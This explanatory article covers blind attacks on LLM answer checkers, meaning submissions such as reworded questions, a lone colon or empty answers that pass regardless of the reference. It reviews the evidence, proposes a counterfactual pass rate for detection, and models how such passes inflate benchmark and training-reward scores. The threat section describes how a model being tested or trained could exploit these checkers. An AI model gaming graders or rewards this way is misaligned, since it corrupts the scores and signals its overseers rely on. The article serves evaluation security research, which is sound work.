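# Blind Attacks on LLM Answer Checkers: Submissions That Pass Whatever the Correct Answer Is

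## How a language model checks an answer against a reference

Many tests of AI systems use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to mark the answers. The model receives a question, a submitted answer and a reference answer, which the test's makers consider correct, and outputs whether the two answers mean the same thing. A blind attack is a way of writing submissions that such a checker accepts whatever the correct answer is, without knowing that answer or seriously trying to find it. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) named and formally defined the attack in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, where they tested submissions that only reword the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that LLM checkers sometimes accept a submission consisting of a single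 colon.

### The inputs and the verdict

An answer checker takes a question q, a candidate answer â (the text that somebody submits for grading) and a reference answer a (the answer stored as correct for that question, which many papers call the ground truth). It returns a single bit:

E(q, â, a) ∈ {0, 1}

The evaluator E is the language model together with its prompt, since the same model can grade quite differently under another prompt. E outputs 1 for a pass. Zhao and colleagues have the evaluator output YES or NO instead, and some benchmarks add a third grade for answers that avoid the question, but only the top grade counts toward a score of correct answers.

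Only the evaluator has access to the reference. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) is a field experiment with a graduate economics exam. The evaluator started each grading in a fresh conversation, with the verified answer and a worked solution in its prompt. The models taking the exam had neither. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who had the reference could just submit it.

The evaluator has to compare â with the a it received, even if a is out of date or wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They replaced reference answers with other names or terms, wrote candidate sentences to fit either the old or the new reference, and had thirteen models grade them. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while that of the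 newer GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Most of the lost accuracy came from evaluators failing answers that matched the swapped reference, apparently because those answers contradicted what the model had learned in training. A blind attack causes roughly the opposite error, a pass where there should be none, but in both cases the verdict does not reflect whether â matches a.

### Why operators use a language model for this

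Liu and colleagues illustrate the task with the question "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in which city?" The reference answer is "Salt Lake City". They had GPT-4o write a correct answer, a wrong answer and a blind submission:

| Candidate answer | What it is | Right verdict | Exact string match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City." | Correct | Pass | Fail |
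| "Denver" | Wrong | Fail | Fail |
| "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" | Blind: the question, reworded | Fail | Fail |

The oldest way to check an answer is to compare it with the reference character by character. This handles "Denver" and the reworded question correctly, but rejects a correct answer that contains seven extra words.

A slightly better rule passes any answer that contains the reference. It gets all three rows right but fails on other questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and the rule can fail there in two ways. For the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference is "Wout Weghorst", so the rule passes "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which is wrong.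 For the names of Barack Obama's children, the reference is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama", so the rule rejects "sasha and malia obama", which is right.

Rules work well where answers have a rigid form. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, extracts multiple-choice letters with a text pattern and sends short answers to a language model, which should accept any mathematically or legally equivalent phrasing. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on a training method, applies rules first wherever it can. For search questions, it checks for an exact match and sends only the answers that fail to a language model, which recovers correct answers that are worded differently.

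Comparing strings first and using the language model only when they don't match saves money and lets correct answers pass even if they are worded differently from the reference, but it offers little protection against blind submissions. A blind submission almost never equals the reference string, so if the system extracts it as an answer, the language model grades it.

Operators also have to decide how far an answer's wording may differ from the reference. The prompt in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of early-literacy knowledge, allows only differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing. During the benchmark's development, many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of expected answers. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, accepts aliases, units and brief paraphrases. *StudyBench* (2026), on olympiad-level physics and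 astronomy, allows unit conversion, reasonable rounding and equivalent algebraic forms. Each allowance prevents some correct answers from being failed, but it also makes part of the decision depend on a model's output instead of a rule that anyone can inspect.

### Where these evaluators work

The most visible use of this kind of checking is in benchmarks with short reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. About a quarter are multiple choice. Although the paper labels the rest "exact-match", OpenAI's o3-mini decides whether a response is correct and accepts equivalent formats, such as a decimal for a fraction. The peer-reviewed version, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published in *Nature*, keeps this set-up.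 On its leaderboard page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs names the exact version of o3-mini and warns that another model or prompt could change the verdict on edge cases, such as how much precision to demand. SimpleQA similarly uses a prompted ChatGPT model as its evaluator.

False passes are a greater concern in competitions, where the person who writes the submission gains from them. Liu and colleagues had this setting in mind. A contestant who wants a place on the leaderboard has a reason to submit a reworded question, unlike a benchmark team grading its own runs, which has no obvious reason to do so.

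The remaining large use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model in training (the policy) produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. When questions have reference answers, an evaluator can supply the reward. Zhao and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which YES becomes a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. Training teams, like benchmark teams, adopted language models as evaluators because rule-based methods cannot handle open-ended or unstructured answers. If an output with no content earns reward, training will make it more common, even if nobody intends an attack.

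### Grading without a reference is a different task

Much of the writing about LLM "judges" concerns a different task, in which the model picks the better of two answers or scores one answer for quality, without a reference answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists known biases in this kind of judging, which favor longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from the judge's own model family. A submission can exploit any of these biases, but the idea of a blind attack does not apply because there is no reference to bypass.

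The same paper gives a sense of how much a judge model relies on the reference. When the prompt included the grading material, changing how much the judge reasoned moved its marks by at most 0.006. When the experimenters removed that material, including the official answer, the marks became far less reliable and rose, and the amount of reasoning affected them again. A judge that ignores the reference is therefore doing the harder, less reliable task of grading without one, while its operator still believes it is comparing answers with the reference.

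### What the evaluator receives

Liu and colleagues' grading prompt is four sentences long. It gives the question and its true answer, quotes the "user input", and tells the model to output 1 if the input "aligns with the question" and 0 if it states an answer that differs from the reference.

Taken literally, those instructions allow a checker to accept the reworded question. "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" aligns with the question and contains no answer that could differ from the reference. A human reader would understand what the instructions mean, but their wording may have caused some of the failures that Liu and colleagues report, so an operator with a better prompt may get different results.

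SimpleQA's prompt is much longer. It contains worked examples of each grade, followed by notes on numbers, typing errors and omitted details, the new question with its reference and candidate answer, and finally a request for one letter. Under its rules, the reworded Olympics question should be graded "not attempted", because it omits the important information and does not contradict the reference. One of the worked examples for that grade is a similar reply, which asks which Obama the question means.

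Rules written in prose can contradict each other, though. One note in the prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, but a later note about omitted units counts "1.75" as correct when the reference is 1.73 m. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, includes an explicit acceptable range in the reference for numerical questions, which leaves less for the model to decide.

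Some prompts add an extraction step. *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a medical benchmark that adapts the instructions from Humanity's Last Exam, has the evaluator write down the final answer it finds in the response, or "None" if there isn't one, then explain how that answer compares with the reference, and only then output yes or no. For the reworded question, the evaluator should extract "None" and output no. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly counts refusals and responses without a final answer as incorrect. Both approaches are sensible, but a language model has to read the submission to extract the answer, so the extraction can go wrong in the same way as the verdict.

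In all these prompts, unlike in string matching, the submission is part of the same text as the instructions. The simplest example is *Cortex* (2026), which uses a shortened SimpleQA prompt and puts the grading rules, the question, the reference and the candidate answer into one user message, with no separate system instruction. The candidate answer comes between the label "Predicted answer:" and a closing instruction to reply with a letter. A person can tell from the labels who wrote each part, but the model receives one continuous sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the candidate answer can influence the verdict just as the operator's own sentences do. A string comparison treats the submission purely as data, so no submission can change how the comparison works.

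Benchmarks also differ in how much of a submission they show the checker. *StudyBench* includes the full solution alongside the extracted answer, so an attacker can write pages of text. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* removes reasoning traces before grading because they would be much longer than the answer.

### Counting the errors

An evaluator can be wrong in two directions. A false negative is a fail for a correct candidate answer, such as the full sentence about Salt Lake City. A false positive is a pass for anything else, whether that is "Denver" or the reworded question. Two ratios summarise them:

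- recall = correct answers passed ÷ all correct answers
- precision = correct answers passed ÷ all answers passed

Suppose an evaluator passes the Salt Lake City sentence and the reworded question but fails "Denver". Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/2. Exact string matching passes none of the three submissions, so its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined.

Precision depends heavily on what people submit. Liu and colleagues graded 600 correct answers, 600 wrong answers and 600 reworded questions. GPT-4o, as the evaluator, passed 587 of the correct answers and 7 of the wrong ones, for a recall of 97.8% and a precision of 98.8% on those 1,200 submissions. Including the reworded questions lowers precision to 50.2%, although the model, prompt and recall are unchanged. A pooled error rate can therefore look good or bad depending on how many blind submissions it includes. It is better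 to measure these separately with a blind pass rate, which is the share of blind submissions that the evaluator passes. Papers usually call this the attack success rate or the false positive rate.

Most of the checks that benchmark makers publish test evaluators on sincere answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded completions by hand, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the evaluator on two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions afresh. The evaluator failed 56 of those answers, 15 of which were correct. Recall was about 98% if none of the 944 passes was a false positive, an assumption Wei and colleagues also make when they estimate how many of their reference answers are faulty. In *Wrong and More Confident*, a second evaluator from another company confirmed 1,485 of 1,491 passes. *Mr.LHDR* reports no check against human labels. These figures are decent evidence that evaluators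 grade honest attempts well, but they give very little evidence of how evaluators grade text that makes no attempt to answer. Agreement between two evaluators is even weaker evidence of this, because two models with the same weakness will agree on the wrong verdict.

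## What makes a submission a blind attack, and how it differs from a wrong answer

A flawed evaluator may fail "Denver" because it isn't the reference answer, but pass the reworded Olympics question whatever the reference answer is. Liu and colleagues define this difference formally. Their definition captures the idea but needs some changes before an operator can use it to measure anything.

### Definition 1

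Liu and colleagues describe an attacker by a strategy φ, which is a fixed procedure for turning a question into a submission, so that â = φ(q). "Reword the question" is a strategy, and so is "submit a colon every time". The procedure takes q as its input and never a. Definition 1 in their paper calls φ a blind attack strategy if, for all possible questions q,

E(q, â, a) ⊥ a | q, â, where â = φ(q)

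The symbol ⊥ stands for "is independent of" and the vertical bar for "given". For someone who already knows the question and the submission, learning the reference answer gives no further help in predicting the verdict. It follows that for any two references a₁ and a₂,

P[E(q, â, a₁) = 1] = P[E(q, â, a₂) = 1]

The equation compares probabilities because a language model can return different verdicts on the same prompt. Liu and colleagues ran their evaluators at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to each output.

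Besides rewording, Liu and colleagues' definition covers direct prompt injection, where the submission contains instructions meant to override the operator's. They mention early experiments in which recent models resisted such injection fairly well, but give no figures. They chose rewording as the subtler option.

Whether a strategy is a blind attack depends on the evaluator as well as the submission. In one test, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, passed 523 of 600 reworded questions, but it also passed 502 of 600 ordinary wrong answers. Rewording the question barely counts as an attack on this evaluator, since it passes most ordinary wrong answers too.

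### Repairing the definition

Liu and colleagues use Definition 1 to motivate a detection method and do not examine the definition's edge cases. The problems below come from working through the formula, not from their experiments.

The formula contains no requirement that the submission passes. Suppose somebody answers "I don't know" to every question. A competent evaluator fails this against every reference, so the verdict is independent of the reference and the strategy counts as a blind attack. By the same logic, rewording the question is a blind attack on an exact string matcher, which rejects the reworded question every time. Liu and colleagues clearly don't mean this, since they describe attacks as attempts to get a favorable judgment, but the pass appears only in their prose. Writing it into the formula gives

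P[E(q, â, a) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε for every a

where ε is a small number such as 0.05. This condition does most of the work of the original one as well. If the pass probability lies between 0.95 and 1 for every reference, then no two references can differ by more than 0.05, so the verdict is almost independent of the reference anyway.

Another problem is that a benchmark normally stores one reference answer per question. For the question about the 2002 Winter Olympics, the reference is always "Salt Lake City". A quantity that never varies is independent of everything, so on a fixed dataset every strategy satisfies Definition 1, including answering correctly. The definition is meaningful only if someone deliberately changes the reference, which means keeping q and â the same, writing a different a into the prompt, and grading again to see whether the verdict changes. Statisticians call such a change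 an intervention, as opposed to observing the values already in the data. The equation with a₁ and a₂ can naturally be read as describing an intervention, and the detection rule in the same paper relies on one such swap. In many fields intervening is the hard part of answering a causal question, but here it only takes editing a field in the prompt and calling the model once more.

An operator who intervenes must choose a substitute for the true answer. Liu and colleagues had a model produce an unrelated answer, so "Penguin" might replace "The Athenians", the name of a singer's backing group. Lee and colleagues stayed closer to the question, either drawing another answer of the same type from the dataset, so that a person replaced a person, or having GPT-5 write a plausible wrong answer. The substitute must not match the submission, because a pass would then be the right verdict.

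"For all possible questions" is also too strict. GPT-4o passed 575 of the 600 reworded questions. If the definition requires a pass every time, the 25 failures mean that rewording is not a blind attack on GPT-4o, though it would still be a serious problem for anyone running a competition. An evaluator may also let through an occasional blind submission that nobody could benefit from. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that its answer grader passed 3 of 100 empty answers in constructed tests. A contestant who relied on empty answers would score only 3%, and a yes-or-no definition handles neither this case nor the GPT-4o case well.

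### The counterfactual pass rate

A graded measure solves this. Take one question q, one submission â, and K substituted references a′₁, …, a′ₖ that have nothing to do with the submission. The counterfactual pass rate is the share of them against which the evaluator still outputs a pass:

CPR(q, â) = (1/K) × [E(q, â, a′₁) + … + E(q, â, a′ₖ)]

Suppose an evaluator grades three submissions on the Olympics question against the true reference and five substitutes, with these invented verdicts:

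| Reference in the prompt | "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City." | "Denver" | "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salt Lake City (true) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Oslo | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Turin | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Marie Curie | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Penguin | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 42 kilometres | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Counterfactual pass rate** | **0/5** | **0/5** | **4/5** |

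The rate excludes the row for the true reference, but the operator still needs that row to tell the correct answer from "Denver."

We can score a strategy, rather than a single submission, by averaging the rate over many questions. If rewording scores 4/5 on the Olympics question, 5/5 on a question about the date of the Declaration of Independence, and 0/5 on "Can you marry your cousin in Australia?", its average is 0.6. The zero is plausible because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo misread this last question as suggesting that such marriages are allowed, when the reference was "No". An evaluator that treats a reworded question as a claim can compare that claim with the reference, so its verdict can depend on the reference.

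The average pass rate doesn't show how passes are distributed across questions. A rate of 0.6 could mean that the attack always works on three in five questions and never on the rest, or that it works 60% of the time on every question. A contestant would expect the same score either way, but the operator would want to know which it is, because the first pattern suggests that something about the questions matters and the second suggests randomness in the verdicts.

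Results from a small K are also weaker evidence than they seem. An evaluator with a true pass rate of 55% would pass all five of five substitutes about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With twenty passes out of twenty, the same calculation rules out rates below about 86%, provided that the substitutes are a fair sample of the references the operator cares about.

### Five kinds of submission

The table below shows the expected verdicts on the Olympics question. The evaluator compares properly in every row except the last, where the attack succeeds.

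| Submission | Example | Against the true reference | Against an unrelated substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | "Salt Lake City" | Pass | Fail |
| Ordinary wrong answer | "Denver" | Fail | Fail |
| Honest guess | Any city that seems likely | Pass if the guess is lucky, otherwise fail | Fail |
| Several candidates | "Denver, Oslo or Salt Lake City" | Fail under a strict rule; pass under a lenient one if the list includes the reference | Fail |
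| Blind attack | "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" | Pass | Pass |

The ordinary wrong answer fails in both columns because it matches neither the original reference nor the unrelated substitute. Its verdict still depends on the reference, and should change to a pass if the operator writes the submitted answer, "Denver", into the reference field. A full test of whether an evaluator uses the reference therefore needs two kinds of swap, one to a reference that the submission doesn't match and one to a reference that it does.

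Guessing is the easiest case to confuse with a blind attack, because the guesser doesn't know the reference answer either. In StrategyQA, one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, the reference answers are true or false. A contestant who always answers "true" without reading the questions will pass on about half of them if the two answers are equally common. The evaluator is working correctly despite this high blind pass rate, because changing any reference from "true" to "false" would change the verdict on that question. The contestant has exploited the small number of possible answers. Changing the evaluator wouldn't help, so the remedy is to ask questions with more possible answers or to correct the scores for chance.

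A submission is a blind attack only if it was written without the reference and the verdict on it doesn't depend on the reference. A raw pass rate can't establish the second condition. For example, an evaluator that passes half of all blind submissions on true-or-false questions could be making no errors or many.

Submissions that list several candidates are harder to classify, partly because grading rules differ. The grading prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a paper on estimating model uncertainty, marks "X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate is right. The grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* likewise rejects incompatible alternatives. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave its human annotators a looser rule that allows extra information if it is neither wrong nor in conflict with the rest of the answer. All three rules should reject "Denver, Oslo or Salt Lake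 City".

A rule that only checks whether the answer contains the reference will pass a list of guesses that includes it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses such a rule for reading-comprehension questions, with a length cap so that copying out the whole passage doesn't earn a pass. The answer may be up to five times as long as the reference or fifteen tokens longer, whichever allows more. If each word counts as one token, the limit for "Salt Lake City" is 18 tokens, so the eight-word answer "Denver, Oslo, Turin, Nagano or Salt Lake City" would pass.

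A list of answers becomes a blind attack as it grows. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a submission could in principle list them all. A lenient evaluator would pass that list against every possible AIME answer but fail it against "Penguin". The list's counterfactual pass rate would be 1 if measured with other AIME answers and 0 if measured with unrelated substitutes. Similarly, under a rule without a length cap, a copied passage passes against any reference taken from it. An operator should therefore probably include substitutes of the same type as the true answer, even though absurd ones are less likely to match a submission by accident.

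### When the evaluator overrules the reference

An evaluator can also ignore the reference without an attack, by relying on its own knowledge instead. Lee and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate this failure, in which they swapped the references on science questions, and found it in GPT-4o.

Each question has an original and a swapped reference, and an answer to match each, which gives four pairings. Original with original and swapped with swapped should pass, and the other two should fail. The questions came from four public datasets, with up to 1,000 from each, and the prompt came from SimpleQA. Only swaps that conflicted with the models' own knowledge were kept, and people checked the swapped references and the answers.

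An evaluator can make a different error on each of the two pairings with a swapped reference. It may fail an answer that matches the swapped reference, or pass the original answer although it no longer matches. The error rates below are for the science dataset, SciQ, with a randomly chosen substitute of the same type, and are calculated as 100 minus the accuracies in the paper.

| Evaluator | Wrongly fails an answer that matches the swapped reference | Wrongly passes the original answer |
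| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 7.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the wrongful fails. This is fair for GPT-4o, but the last three models in the table, which all reason at length before answering, mostly err by passing answers they should fail. The right-hand column matters more here because it gives the counterfactual pass rate for correct answers, with one substitute per question. For Qwen-2.5-72B, this rate is 77%. A correct answer that passes against both the true and the substituted reference produces the same two verdicts as a successful blind attack, so a detection rule that relies on those verdicts will flag honest submissions as attacks if the evaluator often overrules references.

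The evidence that the models' own knowledge causes this is fairly good. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues took questions that an evaluator had answered differently from the original reference and used the evaluator's answer as the new reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the models could follow the grading instructions when the reference agreed with them. The drop was larger when the substitute was a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model has less reason to stick to one answer.

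Instructions helped only partly. Under random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o lost 48.7 percentage points of accuracy. Telling it to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, adding worked examples with swapped references left it at 49.2, and asking it to reason first increased it to 66.2. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer had been changed to "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the right answer was Shere Khan, then marked the answer wrong. Lee and colleagues read 50 such traces, all picked because reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that the model explicitly rejected the reference in every one. When the swaps used plausible substitutes instead of random ones, reasoning first reduced the loss on all four datasets.

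It is less clear how much of this applies to newer models. Lee and colleagues write that every evaluator they tested loses substantial accuracy under swapped references, but the newest model in the study, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, never lost more than 2.8 points in any of their eight comparisons. They also found no steady improvement with size among the open models, so a larger evaluator is not necessarily safe.

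### Subtle errors and absurd substitutes

An earlier experiment varied how wrong the reference was. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had three people judge whether each response was correct. Language models then graded the responses using different kinds of reference. For the "wrong" references, people edited a correct one to change its final answer while keeping its style. The "random" references came from other questions.

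They measured agreement with the human judgments by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer itself, the results were:

| Reference in the prompt | Agreement with human judgments (kappa) |
| --- | --- |
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Random, from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong, subtly edited | 0.21 |

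The human judgments in this table are about whether a response is correct, not whether it matches the reference in the prompt. An evaluator that strictly followed a random reference would reject almost every response, correct or not, so its verdicts would contain no information about the truth and its kappa would be close to 0. The models' kappa with a random reference was 0.50, about the same as without any reference, given margins of error of 0.08 on both figures. They seem to have ignored the irrelevant text and graded from their own knowledge.

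The models followed the subtly wrong references much more closely, rejecting a large share of correct responses, as they should if they are grading by the reference. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern, with random substitutes generally causing larger drops than plausible ones. An absurd substitute is the least likely to match a submission by accident, but an evaluator is also most likely to ignore it, and then correct answers pass when they should fail.

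Krumdick and colleagues also examined cases where models passed a response despite a wrong reference. Most were plain mistakes, but GPT-4o several times identified the error in the reference and did not follow it. In their example, an editor had switched the reference's definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two American retirement products. The response gave the correct definitions. GPT-4o listed the inaccuracies in the reference and passed the response, although the prompt stated that the reference answer is always correct.

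### Telling overruling from a blind attack

Both failures break the requirement that an evaluator's verdict change when a new reference changes the right verdict. But to exploit an evaluator that overrules references, a submission has to contain an answer that the model judges to be true. A reworded question or a colon contains no answer, so the model's knowledge of winter sports can't explain why it passes. An operator can distinguish the two failures by grading both a correct answer and a reworded question against the same substituted references. If only the correct answer passes, the evaluator is probably overruling the reference. If the reworded question passes, the evaluator is open to blind attacks, whatever other faults it has.

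Overruling also doesn't cause a correct answer to be rejected when the stored reference is right, because the model's knowledge and the reference then lead to the same verdict. A blind attack wrongly passes in ordinary grading, where the prompt contains the true reference.

The two failures can overlap when a contestant submits whatever the evaluator model itself would answer. The contestant doesn't know the reference, but on questions where the evaluator grades by its own answer instead of the reference, the submission passes even if that answer is wrong. On those questions the submission satisfies the repaired definition, but it isn't blind, because the contestant has made a sincere attempt. In a related result, Krumdick and colleagues found that models passed their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The gap was especially large when the models graded without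 a reference or with one they had written themselves, and a correct human-written reference reduced it.

An evaluator can have good reason to overrule its reference, because references are sometimes wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 model-written references from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, and found 15 that were incorrect or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. *Theoria* (2026) takes its test questions from a re-checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had to sort the items into verified, revised and uncertain ones. Strict comparison can also fail when a reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that evaluators that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out.

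However, a model's knowledge is least useful on the questions where the operator most needs a reference. When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference, its agreement with the human judgments was 0.46 on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on those it couldn't. A correct human-written reference raised the 0.21 to 0.67. An evaluator that overrules references it disagrees with loses part of that gain, and the operator can't tell from the verdict alone when this has happened.

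The instructions Krumdick and colleagues gave their human annotators avoid the dilemma. The annotators always graded as if the reference were correct, and noted any errors they found in it in a separate field. An operator could give a language model the same instructions. Suspected errors in the reference would then go to a person who can correct them, and the verdict would remain a comparison between the submission and the reference.

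## Why a verdict that ignores the reference is a security failure

Every evaluator makes mistakes, such as misreading units or failing to recognize a synonym. Passing a submission that only rewords the question is a security problem as well as an accuracy problem, because a contestant can cause this mistake deliberately, on nearly every question, without knowing anything about the subject.

### What the attacker has and lacks

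A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In a blind attack, the attacker knows the question, can submit any text as an answer, and wants a pass. The attacker doesn't have the reference answer and can't edit the operator's prompt or code.

An attacker who had the reference answer would just submit it. A blind attack doesn't require the reference, so anyone who can read the questions can attempt it.

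An attacker doesn't need to know which model does the grading, though knowing could help them choose a submission. Liu and colleagues sent their 600 reworded questions to seven evaluators, and even the most resistant, GPT-3.5-turbo, passed 371 of them. All seven received the same loosely worded prompt, so these rates, and the ones below from the same experiment, may not hold for other prompts.

Attackers also differ in how much they find out about earlier attempts:

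| Attacker | Result of a pass | Feedback on earlier attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A contestant in a competition | A higher place on the leaderboard | The score, if the organisers publish one |
| A model taking a benchmark | A higher score for its developer | Usually none |
| A policy in training | A reward | The reward for every output |

The policy gets the most feedback, so it is best placed to find a weakness by trial and error.

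In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They accepted an exploit only if it ran through the benchmark's official entry point and used only information and actions available to a model during the test. They did not allow altering the set-up beforehand. These conditions are sensible, and a blind submission easily meets them because it is just text in the answer field.

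### A login page that doesn't check the password

A checker that ignores the reference answer is like a login page that never compares what visitors type with the stored password. Customers who enter the right password get in, so tests with honest customers don't reveal the flaw. Guarding the stored password more carefully doesn't help, because an intruder doesn't need it. Similarly, keeping reference answers secret stops contestants from copying them but doesn't stop a blind attack.

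When used as the evaluator, o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, is most like a login page that rejects nearly every wrong password but admits anyone who types "What is the password?" A tester who tried a few hundred ordinary wrong passwords would conclude that the page works.

The comparison with a password login has limits. Someone who works out another person's password has broken in, but a contestant who works out the reference answer has done what the test asks. An answer checker also can't demand an exact match as a login page can, so some wrong passes are probably unavoidable.

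A wrongly accepted password also does more damage than a wrongly accepted answer, because it opens a whole account rather than earning a single mark. A login page that accepted 3% of empty passwords would be useless, since an intruder could keep trying until one worked. In an answer checker, the same rate would change scores only slightly. People who run answer checkers therefore need to know how often blind submissions pass and how that affects the scores.

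### What a pass is worth as evidence

A pass is evidence that an answer is correct only if correct answers pass more often than other submissions do. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | correct answer) ÷ P(pass | other submission)

The odds that an answer is correct after it passes equal the odds before grading multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the operator learns nothing from the pass.

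In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, o1 passed 591 of 600 correct answers and 5 of 600 ordinary wrong ones. A correct answer was therefore about 118 times as likely to pass as an ordinary wrong one (the likelihood ratio, 591/5). If a submission is equally likely to be a correct answer or an ordinary wrong one, a pass raises the probability that it is correct from 50% to about 99%.

However, o1 also passed 599 of the 600 reworded questions. For correct answers compared with reworded questions, the ratio is 591/599, or about 0.99, so a pass leaves the probability at about 50%. A fail is, if anything, evidence that the submission is correct, since o1 failed nine correct answers and only one reworded question. Counts this small don't establish much, though.

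In practice, an operator receives a mix of incorrect submissions. If 1% of them are reworded questions and the rest are ordinary wrong answers, the ratio falls from 118 to about 54. If 10% are reworded questions, it falls to about 9. The value of a pass therefore depends, like precision, on what contestants submit.

### What blind submissions do to a score

Suppose a contestant can answer a share k of the questions correctly and sends blind submissions for the rest. If correct answers pass at rate t and blind submissions at rate b, the expected score is

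S = k·t + (1 − k)·b

This assumes that the contestant can tell which questions it can answer, and that b is the same on the others.

Suppose o1 is the evaluator and a system can answer 40% of the questions. If it answers honestly, it scores 0.4 × 0.985 + 0.6 × 0.008 ≈ 0.40, because its wrong answers almost never pass. If it replaces the wrong answers with reworded questions, it scores 0.4 × 0.985 + 0.6 × 0.998 ≈ 0.99. A system that can't answer any of the questions and rewords them all has an expected score of 0.998.

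Much lower blind pass rates are enough to change a ranking. The table gives expected scores when every correct answer passes (t = 1). The last two rows use the rates for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

| Blind pass rate b | Can answer nothing | Can answer 40% | Can answer 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
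| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At b = 1/3, the system that can answer 40% draws level with an honest rival that can answer 60%, and above that it wins. In general, an attacker overtakes an honest rival with a larger share k′ when

b > (k′ − k) / (1 − k)

Close races are more fragile. Against an honest rival at 45%, the same attacker needs a blind pass rate of only about 8%.

The scores also bunch together as b rises, even if every contestant attacks. Rearranging the formula gives S = b + k·(t − b), so the difference in ability between two attackers is multiplied by t − b. With o1 this factor is about −0.01, so the more capable contestant's expected score is very slightly lower.

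### Why ordinary grading noise is easier to handle

Evaluators also misjudge sincere answers, but statisticians have a way to correct for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same relationship as the score formula, with b as the pass rate of incorrect answers in general. Solving for k turns a raw score into an estimate of true accuracy:

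k = (S − b) / (t − b)

People estimate t and b by labeling a calibration set, a sample of answers that the evaluator has also graded. In the paper's running example, the evaluator passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 40% gets an average raw score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the correction returns (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.40. In simulations with these pass rates, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

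The main version of the method assumes that the chance of a pass depends only on whether the answer is correct. Blind submissions break this assumption because o1 passes them far more often than other incorrect answers. An operator who calibrates on sincere answers would estimate t = 0.985 and b = 0.008. The attacker above can answer 40% of the questions and has a raw score of 0.993. The correction changes that score to about 1.01, which is impossible as an accuracy and further from the truth than the raw score.

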